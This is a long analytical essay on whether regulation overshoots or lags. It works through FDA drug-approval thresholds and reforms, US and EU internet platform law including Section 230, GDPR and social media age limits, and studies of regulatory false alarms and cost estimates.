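If 100 useless and 100 effective drugs for pancreatic cancer were each tested on 1,027 patients, with another 1,027 in a comparison group, a regulator using the 2.5 percent limit would approve two or three of the useless drugs and reject about 19 of the effective ones. The harm would be 2.5 × 0.07 + 19 × 0.71, or about 14. With a 27.9 percent limit, the regulator would approve about 28 useless drugs but reject only about one effective drug, and the harm would fall to about 3.

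A trial gives each drug a score, which averages 0 for useless drugs and *d* for effective ones. The best cutoff for approval is *d*/2 − ln(*r*)/*d*, where *r* is the harm from rejecting an effective drug divided by the harm from approving a useless one. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, ln(*r*) is zero and the cutoff is halfway between the two averages.

For pancreatic cancer, *d* is 2.83 and *r* is about 10, so the cutoff is 1.42 − 0.81, or about 0.6. For prostate cancer, the best trial is larger, so *d* is 4.34, and *r* is about 0.7. That makes the cutoff 2.17 + 0.08, or 2.25. The conventional cutoff for both is 1.96.

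| Disease | Severity | Best limit on false approvals | A 2.5% limit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | Far too strict |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | Far too strict |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5% | Too strict |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | About right |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | Too lax |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | Too lax |

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat 2019), the published version, puts the best limit at 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. In the 2015 version, the conventional limit is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases studied and too lax for the other five. Limits that are too lax do much less harm than limits that are too strict. In the same kind of example, using the best limit for prostate cancer would reduce the harm only from about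 0.22 to 0.18.

The FDA has often been stricter than this comparison suggests, because it traditionally wanted two successful trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing one trial, its chance of passing two separate trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600. That is far below the best limit even for diabetes.

The results depend heavily on the assumed chance that a drug works. If it is 60 percent instead of 50, the best limit for pancreatic cancer rises to 51.2 percent, so a useless drug would be more likely to pass than fail. If only one candidate in ten works, and the trial stays the same size, the best limit is about 8.5 percent. A looser standard would also encourage companies to submit weaker drugs, which would lower the chance that a given drug works.

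Averages can mislead too. Prostate cancer gets a low score partly because many men live with it for years, but a man with an advanced case has more in common with a pancreatic cancer patient.

The FDA hasn't adopted a separate limit for each disease. In January 2026 it issued guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, expresses disappointment that the first design method listed still starts from the rate of false approvals.

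### When patients asked for less protection

The best standard for HIV drugs is now near the conventional limit because good treatments exist. In the mid-1980s there were none, and a diagnosis of AIDS usually meant death within a few years, so the best standard would have been much looser. The FDA approved the first treatment, AZT, in 1987, after a trial in which 19 patients on a placebo died and only one on the drug did. Activists thought the agency was still far too slow with other drugs. In October 1988 about a thousand of them surrounded its headquarters in Maryland, which made the people harmed by delay as visible as those harmed by bad drugs.

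The FDA soon introduced faster procedures for life-threatening diseases. In 1992 it created accelerated approval, which BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* describes as relying on surrogate endpoints. These are measurements, such as a blood count or tumour size, that officials expect will predict whether patients live longer or feel better. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

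Congress also passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Companies began paying fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers and meet deadlines, and review times roughly halved over the next decade. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to approve a drug based on one good trial plus confirmatory evidence.

Both the industry and patients wanted these changes. The patients' support is better evidence that the old rules were too strict, because they would bear the risks. They argued that waiting did great harm to people who were dying, and this argument didn't require showing that new drugs were safer than officials had thought.

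Some activists later came to want more evidence before a drug was approved. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of the AIDS protests, urged the FDA not to approve the drug saquinavir until a larger trial had tested it. Its members had seen that quick approvals could leave patients without reliable information about which drugs to take.

User fees were a better fix than lower standards, because they paid for extra reviewers, who can reduce delay without reducing the evidence required. But Carpenter and colleagues later found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems than other drugs.

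### Vioxx and unfinished trials

Trials before approval can't reveal every danger. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a one in four chance of including at least one such death. If a drug instead makes a common illness somewhat more common, doctors may see many cases without suspecting the drug.

The painkiller Vioxx did the latter. The FDA approved it in 1999, and a large trial in 2000 found several times as many heart attacks in its users as in people taking an older painkiller. The manufacturer, Merck, argued that the older drug might be protecting the heart. The FDA couldn't simply order a new warning, and negotiations over the label lasted until 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found about twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes in users as in people on a placebo. David Graham, an FDA scientist,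 and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order safety studies and new warnings for drugs already on the market, and to restrict how doctors used the riskiest ones. The same law renewed the user fees and kept the review deadlines. Congress tightened the rules that applied after approval, where they had failed, without going back to the slow approvals of the 1970s.

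In 2022 Congress tightened accelerated approval by letting the FDA require companies to start the confirmatory trial before approval, and by making it easier to withdraw drugs that failed. Some companies had taken years over their confirmatory trials, and a drug could stay on sale after its trial failed. In 2021 the FDA had also approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, because it reduced deposits in the brain, although the agency's outside advisers had found little evidence that it helped patients.

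The reform doesn't affect every approval that relies on a surrogate endpoint. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a 2026 study of adult cancer drugs over two decades, in which most approvals were regular ones that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogate endpoints.

### Looser for drugs and stricter for vaccines

The FDA began loosening again in 2025. That June it started offering one- to two-month reviews for drugs that matched national priorities. Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026) counts 22 drugs selected and seven approved within about a year.

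In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and its head of biological products, Vinay Prasad, announced that one main trial plus confirmatory evidence would be enough for approval by default. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) explains that the confirmatory evidence could come from laboratory science, animal studies or related drugs.

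The policy was a smaller change than it sounded. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had only one main trial. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, finds that approvals since 2017 have most often rested on one study, and worries that the evidence is getting weaker. The new default would matter most for common diseases, because the FDA was already approving cancer and rare-disease drugs on one trial.

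RAPS's *This Week at FDA* quotes Makary as saying that one well-designed trial can have the same statistical power as two. He is right about the arithmetic. Suppose the FDA requires two trials, each with a 90 percent chance of detecting an effective drug and a 2.5 percent chance of passing an ineffective one. An effective drug would pass both trials 81 percent of the time, and an ineffective one would pass both 1 time in 1,600. A single trial could match both figures with about 20 percent fewer patients than the two trials combined, but its limit on false positives would have to be 1 in 1,600 instead of 2.5 percent. A second trial also protects against problems that statistics can't detect, such as a badly run hospital site or an unusual group of patients.

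Former FDA officials interviewed for *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Makary resigned in May. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* reports that Makary's acting successor retreated in July from policies made that way, which leaves the one-trial default in doubt. The wider loosening continued, and in October the FDA announced a plan for more flexible reviews of drugs for rare diseases. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Sara Brenner will be the agency's third leader of the year.

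The FDA was stricter with vaccines. According to PBS's *Marty Makary resigning as Trump's FDA chief*, Prasad at first refused to consider a flu vaccine from Moderna, but the FDA reversed that decision after the company threatened a formal challenge. He also planned a stricter approach to vaccines in general, based on a claim about children's deaths for which he published no evidence. A dozen former commissioners denounced the plan, and several of the most controversial proposals were not carried out.

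The same officials trusted drugs more and vaccines less. Their own opinions explain this better than new evidence about danger does, just as party loyalty explains the reversals on net neutrality. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency is still recovering from a mass departure of staff in 2025. If a shortage of reviewers delays approvals, the rules become stricter in practice without anyone changing them.

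### Too strict compared with what?

The British comparison is good evidence that the 1962 amendments made new drugs much more expensive to develop, but it doesn't establish that the amendments overshot. Peltzman valued drugs by what doctors prescribed, so his method can't capture much of the benefit of trials that showed doctors they were prescribing the wrong things. That knowledge lasts for decades and helps patients in countries that didn't pay for the trials. Wardell thought the United States had lost more than it gained, but he wanted to reform drug regulation by releasing drugs earlier and monitoring them better, not to abolish it.

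It is even harder to show that Congress was too strict given what it could have known at the time. By the mid-1960s a spokesman for the American Medical Association was warning that long trials might lead to more deaths than they prevented, so it was possible to imagine the danger. But nobody had measured it, and Peltzman's estimate came eleven years after the law. Britain could watch the American experience for nearly a decade and still chose to require proof of effectiveness. Congress has since allowed faster reviews and fewer trials, but it has never dropped its own requirement for that proof.

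Estimates for individual diseases are more useful to a regulator than a single judgment of the whole law. By these estimates, the conventional limit is too strict by a factor of about eleven for pancreatic cancer and too lax by a factor of about two for prostate cancer. If officials gave less weight to their alarm about every new drug, they would correct the first mistake but make the second one worse.

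## Does a light start correct itself? Internet platforms

American drug law began weak, and Congress strengthened it after two disasters. If legislatures usually correct weak rules like that, they risk little by regulating lightly at first and waiting for evidence. Internet platforms are a good test because the United States left them largely alone in the 1990s and has had about thirty years to reconsider.

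### One strict law, for sixteen months

Congress's first major law on internet content was strict. The Communications Decency Act, which President Clinton signed in February 1996, made it a crime to knowingly send "indecent" material to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" sexual material where minors could see it. A conviction could bring two years in prison. A lower court blocked most of these restrictions within months, and the Supreme Court struck them down in *Reno v. ACLU* in June 1997.

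The Act would have suppressed a lot of speech that adults had a right to see. Congress hadn't defined "indecent", so a museum that posted photographs of nudes couldn't tell whether it was committing a crime. A site could defend itself by checking visitors' credit cards, but most non-commercial sites couldn't afford to. The trial court had found that people rarely came across explicit material by accident, and that reasonably effective blocking software for parents would soon be available. Congress had made no detailed findings and held no hearings on the Act's particular problems.

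Given what could have been known at the time, the indecency rules overshot more clearly than the Red Flag Act or the gene-splicing guidelines did, because the judges relied on facts that Congress could have collected before it voted. But a law that restricts speech can fail the constitutional test even if it does more good than harm. The case is also a poor example of rules loosening with experience, because the courts stepped in before anyone had learned anything from enforcing the provisions.

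Part of the idea has since returned. In June 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The majority noted how much the internet had changed since the 1990s.

### The half that survived

The 1997 ruling left the rest of the Act in place, including Section 230, which protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress wrote Section 230 to undo a New York court's ruling against Prodigy, an early online service (Congressional Research Service, 2019). A Prodigy user had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the court treated Prodigy as the publisher of the accusation because it screened messages and removed some. Another court had earlier found CompuServe, a rival that didn't review its users' posts, not liable. Together the two rulings gave online services a reason not to moderate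 at all.

Section 230 protects online services in two main ways. First, nobody may treat a service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posted. If a user of a review site falsely accuses a restaurant of poisoning its customers, the restaurant can sue the user but not the site. Second, it protects services that remove material in good faith because they find it objectionable. In 1997 a federal appeals court read the first protection broadly, so that a service keeps it even after someone complains about a post.

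The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) describes several limits on the law's protection. A service loses the protection if it helps create what makes the content illegal. The protection doesn't cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, and since 2018 it hasn't covered some sex trafficking claims. Even without it, a site would be liable only if it had broken some other law, and the First Amendment would protect many decisions about what to host.

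The main practical benefit is that judges can dismiss weak cases early. Suppose a site faces 20 lawsuits a year and would win all of them. If getting each one dismissed at the start costs $5,000, the site pays $100,000 a year. If it has to hand over documents and question witnesses first, at $200,000 a case, it pays $4 million.

Section 230 also preempts conflicting state laws. States that thought the rule too weak couldn't simply write a stronger one, which made it harder for a light start to correct itself.

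Within a week of the Supreme Court's ruling, the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. Rinehart (2024) reproduces its five principles in *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better*. The private sector should lead, governments should avoid undue restrictions, and any necessary rules should be minimal, predictable and simple. Governments should also avoid applying old telephone and broadcasting rules to the internet, and should treat it consistently across borders. Under the framework, governments would still prevent fraud and protect competition and privacy.

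Rinehart, who wants to return to this approach, compares it to a start-up's first product because the government starts with a few simple rules and adjusts them as results come in. The United States clearly started with a few simple rules, but it is less clear whether it adjusted them in response to results.

### Growth, and what came with it

Adam Thierer, writing in Discourse (2021), credits Section 230 and the 1997 framework with America's lead in digital technology. By mid-2019, half of the world's 356 private start-ups worth at least $1 billion were American. He also cites a 2018 ranking in which 15 of the 25 most innovative companies were American, including Amazon, Google, Intel, Microsoft, Apple, Facebook, Oracle and Cisco.

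But all of those eight companies except Google and Facebook existed before 1996. Europe also gave websites a liability shield in 2000, so the lack of one can't explain why it produced so few large platforms. The European shield was weaker, since a site could lose it by ignoring a complaint about illegal content. But Europe also had less venture capital and many languages.

*Regulators in Cyberia* (Baker, Hazlett and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar argument, citing estimates by the consultancy McKinsey that the internet accounted for about 21 percent of recent economic growth in developed countries. This is evidence that the internet was valuable, but not evidence for the American rules in particular, because the figure also covers countries with different rules. Section 230 probably mattered a good deal to sites built on what users post, such as Wikipedia and YouTube, but nobody has measured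 how much.

Some problems did go away without much help from the law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that email filters did more against spam than the law Congress passed in 2003, and that better browser security contained spyware. When Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, users were furious that it broadcast their activities to their friends, and the company gave them more control. Companies had a commercial reason to fix these problems because their customers hated them. They have less reason to fix a problem that users don't notice, or one that brings in advertising money.

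Privacy is the clearest example. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, asked Congress for power to make websites tell people what data they collected, give them a choice about how it was used, let them see it and keep it secure. Congress didn't grant that power and has never passed a general privacy law, though it had passed a law in 1998 on data about children under 13. The Cato Institute thinks the rules the FTC wanted might have made Google's search engine much harder to build.

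The weakness of this arrangement became widely known in March 2018. A few years earlier, about 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz on Facebook, which at the time let apps collect data about users' friends too. The quiz's developer obtained data on as many as 87 million people and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

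Facebook had stopped apps from collecting data about users' friends by 2015, which supports the view that companies correct themselves, but it didn't tell the people affected until the scandal broke. The FTC could fine Facebook $5 billion in 2019 only because the company had violated an earlier settlement with the agency, and a company without such a settlement would not have faced a comparable penalty.

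A light start can also become built into the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that the internet's first designers wrote its protocols for a small community of people who trusted one another, and that the resulting security weaknesses persisted long after researchers had noticed them. One 1976 article documented 339 computer crimes, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread across the network, causing the first major internet security failure.

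This fits Collingridge's dilemma well, but it's weaker evidence about regulation. The government itself paid for the early network, and most of the crimes in that article can't have involved the internet, which then linked only a few dozen sites. The early design persisted mainly because every new computer had to work with the old ones. A strict early rule could have entrenched a bad design just as firmly.

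### Europe's rules on personal data

Europe has had a general data protection law since 1995, so its privacy rules did not start light. It replaced that law with a stricter one, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Under the GDPR, companies need a legal ground, such as consent, to use personal data. People can see, correct and often delete what a company holds about them. The maximum fine is 4 percent of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Britain's regulator fined Facebook £500,000 over Cambridge Analytica, the maximum under the older law. The GDPR maximum would have been about $1.6 billion, based on Facebook's 2017 revenue.

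*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), the best-known estimate of the GDPR's harm, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, the paper estimated that the rules would reduce app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

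The fall in new apps matters more than the loss of existing ones, since few people used most of the apps that left. How much it matters depends on whether developers can tell in advance which apps will succeed. Suppose 1,000 apps would have launched and ten would have become popular. If success is pure luck, halving the number of launches means about five fewer popular apps. If developers can predict success, they drop the weakest 500 and consumers lose almost nothing. Janssen and colleagues think success is hard to predict, which is why their estimate is so large.

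The whole store faced the new rules at the same time, so the study relies heavily on timing. It also doesn't put a value on privacy, so it can't show whether the GDPR overshot. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that a week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, and the supplier market was 17 percent more concentrated. This supports Dickinson's complaint that regulation entrenches large firms.

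Evidence of benefits is thinner. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) found that trackers could see 12.5 percent fewer consumers on travel websites once the sites had to ask for consent, so a fair number of people wanted the choice and used it. But *Before and After GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) found little change in how many of nearly two million Android apps contained trackers. In 2025 the French data protection authority estimated that the duty to tell people about data leaks had prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion of losses from identity theft across the EU. The authority enforces the GDPR in France, so it has an interest in a high figure, but even €1.4 billion is modest for a law covering nearly 450 million people.

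European officials have started trying to loosen these rules. In May 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, suggested exempting most companies with fewer than 750 employees from some record-keeping. That November it proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, easing limits on training AI systems with such data, and requiring reports only of serious leaks, within 96 hours instead of 72. The same package included changes to the EU AI Act. None can take effect until the European Parliament and the member governments agree. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities backed some of the simplifications but urged lawmakers to reject the narrower definition of personal data.

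The Commission mainly argues that the rules put European companies at a disadvantage. It doesn't claim that misuse of personal data has turned out to be less harmful than people feared. As with the motor car in 1896 and American reactors in 2026, officials are responding to the burden of the rules. Cost studies like Janssen's, published several years before the proposals, are still a form of learning.

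### Europe's rules on platforms

While the Commission was trying to relax its data rules, it began enforcing two newer laws on large platforms. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps the conditional liability shield of 2000 but requires platforms to explain why they remove posts and to let users appeal. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to children, and pay for independent audits. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

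The Digital Markets Act deals with competition, so it has more in common with telephone regulation than with safety rules. It applies to a handful of "gatekeepers", such as Apple, Google and Meta. They must not rank their own products above rivals' or combine data from different services without users' consent, and they have had to comply since March 2024. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Act. In December it fined the social network X €120 million, the first penalty under the Digital Services Act.

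Thierer attacked both laws when the Commission proposed them, predicting that Europe would use fines on American companies to fill gaps in its budget. The fines so far are too small to do that. They're also small compared with the legal maximum, so the laws may be less strict in practice than on paper.

### Age limits and the evidence of harm

The sharpest tightening concerns children. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required the largest social networks to take reasonable steps to keep out anyone under 16, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The government reported in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Denmark and Malaysia had already announced similar plans, and the lower house of the French parliament voted that month for a minimum age of 15.

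Researchers disagree about how much harm these limits could prevent. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) found that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being in surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers. The correlation is weak, and unhappy teenagers may spend more time online for other reasons.

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) has better evidence of cause and effect. Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006, so the study could compare students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by roughly a fifth as much as losing a job typically does. But the students were adults, and Facebook in 2005 had no algorithmic feed or short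 videos, so the study is only indirect evidence of how Instagram affects 13-year-olds today.

As with leaded petrol, the companies selling the product held much of the relevant research. Facebook's researchers reported in 2019 that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. A former employee leaked the finding in 2021, and Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems.

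### American courts go first

In the United States, courts have done more than Congress to tighten the rules. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) describes the first social media addiction case to reach a verdict. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded her $6 million. Meta is appealing. More than 3,000 similar claims are part of the same state proceeding, and at $6 million each they would total over $18 billion.

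These claims concern the design of the platforms, such as features that encourage compulsive use, so the plaintiffs can argue that Section 230 doesn't apply. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued, so a company that fails to get a case dismissed on this ground can't appeal immediately. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that small services will suffer too. By the earlier arithmetic, a service that won every case could still pay forty times as much.

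New Mexico won a $375 million penalty against Meta in March 2026. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that the judge added $567 million in August and ordered a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18.

Later that month Meta settled with most of the other states, agreeing to pay at least $12 billion without admitting wrongdoing. According to *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026), the main changes to its products are a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which only a parent can change, and no access for them between midnight and 6 a.m. The settlement needed court approval, according to the California Attorney General's Office. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms too weak.

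Under one clause, Meta will pay the states another $5 billion if they persuade its competitors to accept similar limits. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, could find no precedent for a company paying officials to impose rules on its rivals. TikTok then agreed to pay Alabama $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it.

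Meta (2026) says that the protections will work only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them. This claim has some merit, since a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open another app. The clause also protects Meta's market share. Both motives favor stricter rules, so the deal is a good example of industry influence producing them.

The settlement also avoids a constitutional problem. Judges have blocked, on free speech grounds, several state laws that restrict minors' use of social media. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports concern that the settlement's terms wouldn't have survived the same scrutiny if a legislature or court had imposed them. Courts struck down the strict law of 1996 under the First Amendment, which still makes it hard for legislators to tighten the light regulation that followed.

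Lawsuits should in principle produce evidence as well as penalties. Judges chose a few test cases to show both sides how juries would react, but most of these have settled before a verdict. Dickinson told Bansal that the companies have decent defences, especially on whether a particular feature caused the harm, but are settling even cases they might win. Stringency has risen a good deal without the courts establishing how much harm the platforms do.

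### Why Congress hasn't changed Section 230

Congress has added only one exception to Section 230 since 1996, for sex trafficking in 2018, and the results were disappointing. Three years later, government auditors found that prosecutors had used its new criminal offence only once, and federal agents had seized the main website it was aimed at before the law took effect. Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* describes a later bill to study whether closing websites had made life more dangerous for sex workers, who had used them to screen clients.

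Members of Congress have proposed dozens of other changes. The Congressional Research Service divides most of them into two groups. Some would make platforms liable for more of what they host, so that they take more down. Others would make them liable for removing lawful posts, so that they leave more up. A majority may dislike Section 230, but each side would probably prefer the present law to the other side's version. In 2024 leaders of both parties on a House committee tried to force an agreement by proposing to end Section 230 after 2025, but Congress didn't pass the proposal.

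Lobbying by the platforms surely contributed to the deadlock, but disagreement among the reformers could have produced it alone. Reformers also deadlocked over proposals specifically about children. In June 2026 the House passed a package of online safety bills. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the package "toothless", and that a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reports that the main dispute is whether platforms should have a legal "duty of care". The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. In October Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass the bill quickly.

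The most likely change to platforms' liability in late 2026 is narrower. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that senators have added a measure to the annual defence bill that would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it. Its sponsors introduced a separate bill in November to stop companies from forcing such cases into private arbitration. A law professor told the senators that the right to sue could be worth little without that bill.

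Congress has acted faster when it could require something specific without reopening Section 230. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated fakes, within 48 hours of a request. Platforms had a year to set up a system for handling these requests.

### How long the correction took

The regulatory lag, the time from good evidence of a harm to a binding rule that addresses it, varies a lot between these problems.

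| Problem | Good evidence | First binding rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of personal data, United States | 2000 | 2020 (California's general privacy law) | 20 years; no general federal law after 26 |
| Sexual deepfakes, United States | 2017 | 2026 (removal within 48 hours) | 9 years |
| Social media and minors, Australia | 2019 or 2022 | 2025 (minimum age of 16) | 6 or 3 years |
| Social media and minors, United States | 2019 or 2022 | 2026 (New Mexico court order) | 7 or 4 years; no general federal law |

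The starting dates are debatable. The first is the year of the FTC's request, and the second is the year fake pornographic videos of celebrities began to spread online. For minors, the earlier date is that of Facebook's internal research, and the later one is that of the study of colleges. Someone who thinks neither is good evidence about children could fairly say that Australia acted before there was good evidence, and that its law may be an overshoot.

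The American rules did get stricter, but mostly because of California, juries and foreign governments. Congress left the text of Section 230 almost as it was in 1996. If only other institutions correct a light start, they do so more slowly where national law preempts the states, as Section 230 partly does. Lawsuits can compensate some of the people a platform has already harmed, but a teenager who was 13 in 2019 was an adult before any of these limits existed.

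Australia's law could eventually produce better evidence than the American trials have. Its age limit took effect on a single date in December 2025 and covers only children under 16. Researchers can therefore compare these children with slightly older teenagers before and after that date, and compare both groups with teenagers in countries without a limit. Counting closed accounts won't be enough, because children can open new ones or move to services the law doesn't cover.

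## What counts across many cases show

People disagree about whether governments overreact to new technology, as some say they did with gene splicing, or act too late, as with leaded petrol. Counting many cases could help resolve this, but nobody seems to have counted how often strict early rules later loosen. Existing counts cover narrower questions, such as how many alarms prove false and how far officials misjudge what rules will cost.

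### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

While preparing its 2001 collection of late warnings, the European Environment Agency asked industry representatives for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from four publications.

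A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk didn't exist. Funding more research didn't count as acting, but requiring a warning label did.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
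| Alarm, but no rule followed | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Only two of the four false alarms led to restrictions on a product. In 1977 the American government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. The mechanism later turned out not to matter in people. In 1968 the FDA withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after a review found fewer surviving offspring among animals fed irradiated food. It approved no further uses of food irradiation until the 1980s. The other two false alarms were a 1976 campaign to vaccinate all Americans against a swine flu that never spread, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

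The rules on saccharin and food irradiation both started strict and later loosened. The government eventually stopped requiring a warning label on saccharin, and the FDA allowed irradiated spices in 1983, two years after a World Health Organization review found irradiated food safe. Hansen and Tickner think both restrictions were reasonable when officials imposed them, which would make them overshoots only in hindsight.

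They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between", but their count can't support so strong a claim. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) published the first version of the count in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007) responded in *Regulatory False Positives* that the count calls many uncertain risks "real" when nobody has demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The count lists Love Canal as a real risk, although Kuran and Sunstein use it as their example of a fear that outlived the evidence.

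The definition of a false alarm is also based on whether a risk exists, not on whether the rule was worth its cost, which is the test for overshoot. Asbestos causes cancer, so the American ban on it could never count as a false alarm, even if the judges were right that parts of the ban cost too much.

The result depends heavily on the uncertain cases. Without the 11 alarms that led to no rule, the four false alarms make up 5 percent of the remaining 77 cases. That share would be 47 percent if governments had regulated all 32 uncertain risks and every one proved harmless. Few of the 32 are likely to be cleared, because it is so hard to prove that something is safe. Hansen and Tickner note that the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer.

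Still, critics had put forward all 88 cases as false alarms, and Hansen and Tickner found good evidence of danger in almost a third of them. Even if Hansen and Tickner were wrong about half of those, 14 of the 88 alarms, or about one in six, would still be real. In the earlier example, a rule was worth having if the chance of danger was above one in twenty. The figures in that example are invented, but they illustrate why a legislature can be right to act on alarms that mostly turn out to be false.

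### What rules were expected to cost

A rule can also overshoot because officials misjudge its cost. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the costs officials had predicted for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety, with the costs later studies found. Officials had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3. The study's 1999 draft, which covered 25 rules, counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 25 percent of the later figure or if that figure fell within the prediction's stated margin of error.

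If officials usually overestimate what rules will cost, they will tend to choose rules that are too weak. New technology explains part of the error. In 1986 nobody had a commercial process for making the refrigerant HFC-134a, but by the early 1990s most new American cars used it in their air conditioners instead of an ozone-destroying gas. People also adapt in simpler ways. Before setting a limit on one pesticide residue, officials estimated that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers destroyed only three.

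But many rules cost less than predicted because they achieved less than officials expected. Suppose officials expect 100 factories to spend $200,000 each on filters, for a total of $20 million. If half of the factories already have filters, or ignore the rule, the total is $10 million. The officials' estimate was right for each filter but twice the actual total, and the rule removes half as much pollution as they expected. Something like this happened with a 1976 rule on coke ovens, where the industry spent far less than expected mainly because many plants didn't fully comply.

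The difference matters for judging overshoot. If the rule in the earlier example turns out to cost half as much as expected, the break-even probability of danger falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, and the rule is easier to justify. If it also prevents only half as much harm, the break-even probability returns to 5 percent.

Harrington and colleagues found that the two main American agencies overestimated the cost of each unit of pollution removed about as often as they underestimated it. For rules that let firms trade pollution permits or pay a fee, however, officials consistently overestimated this cost. Firms under such rules can look for the cheapest method, which officials can't easily predict. When the EPA reappraised its mercury rule, it similarly concluded that rules tend to cost less when firms are free to choose how they comply, according to Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory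 Costs* (2022).

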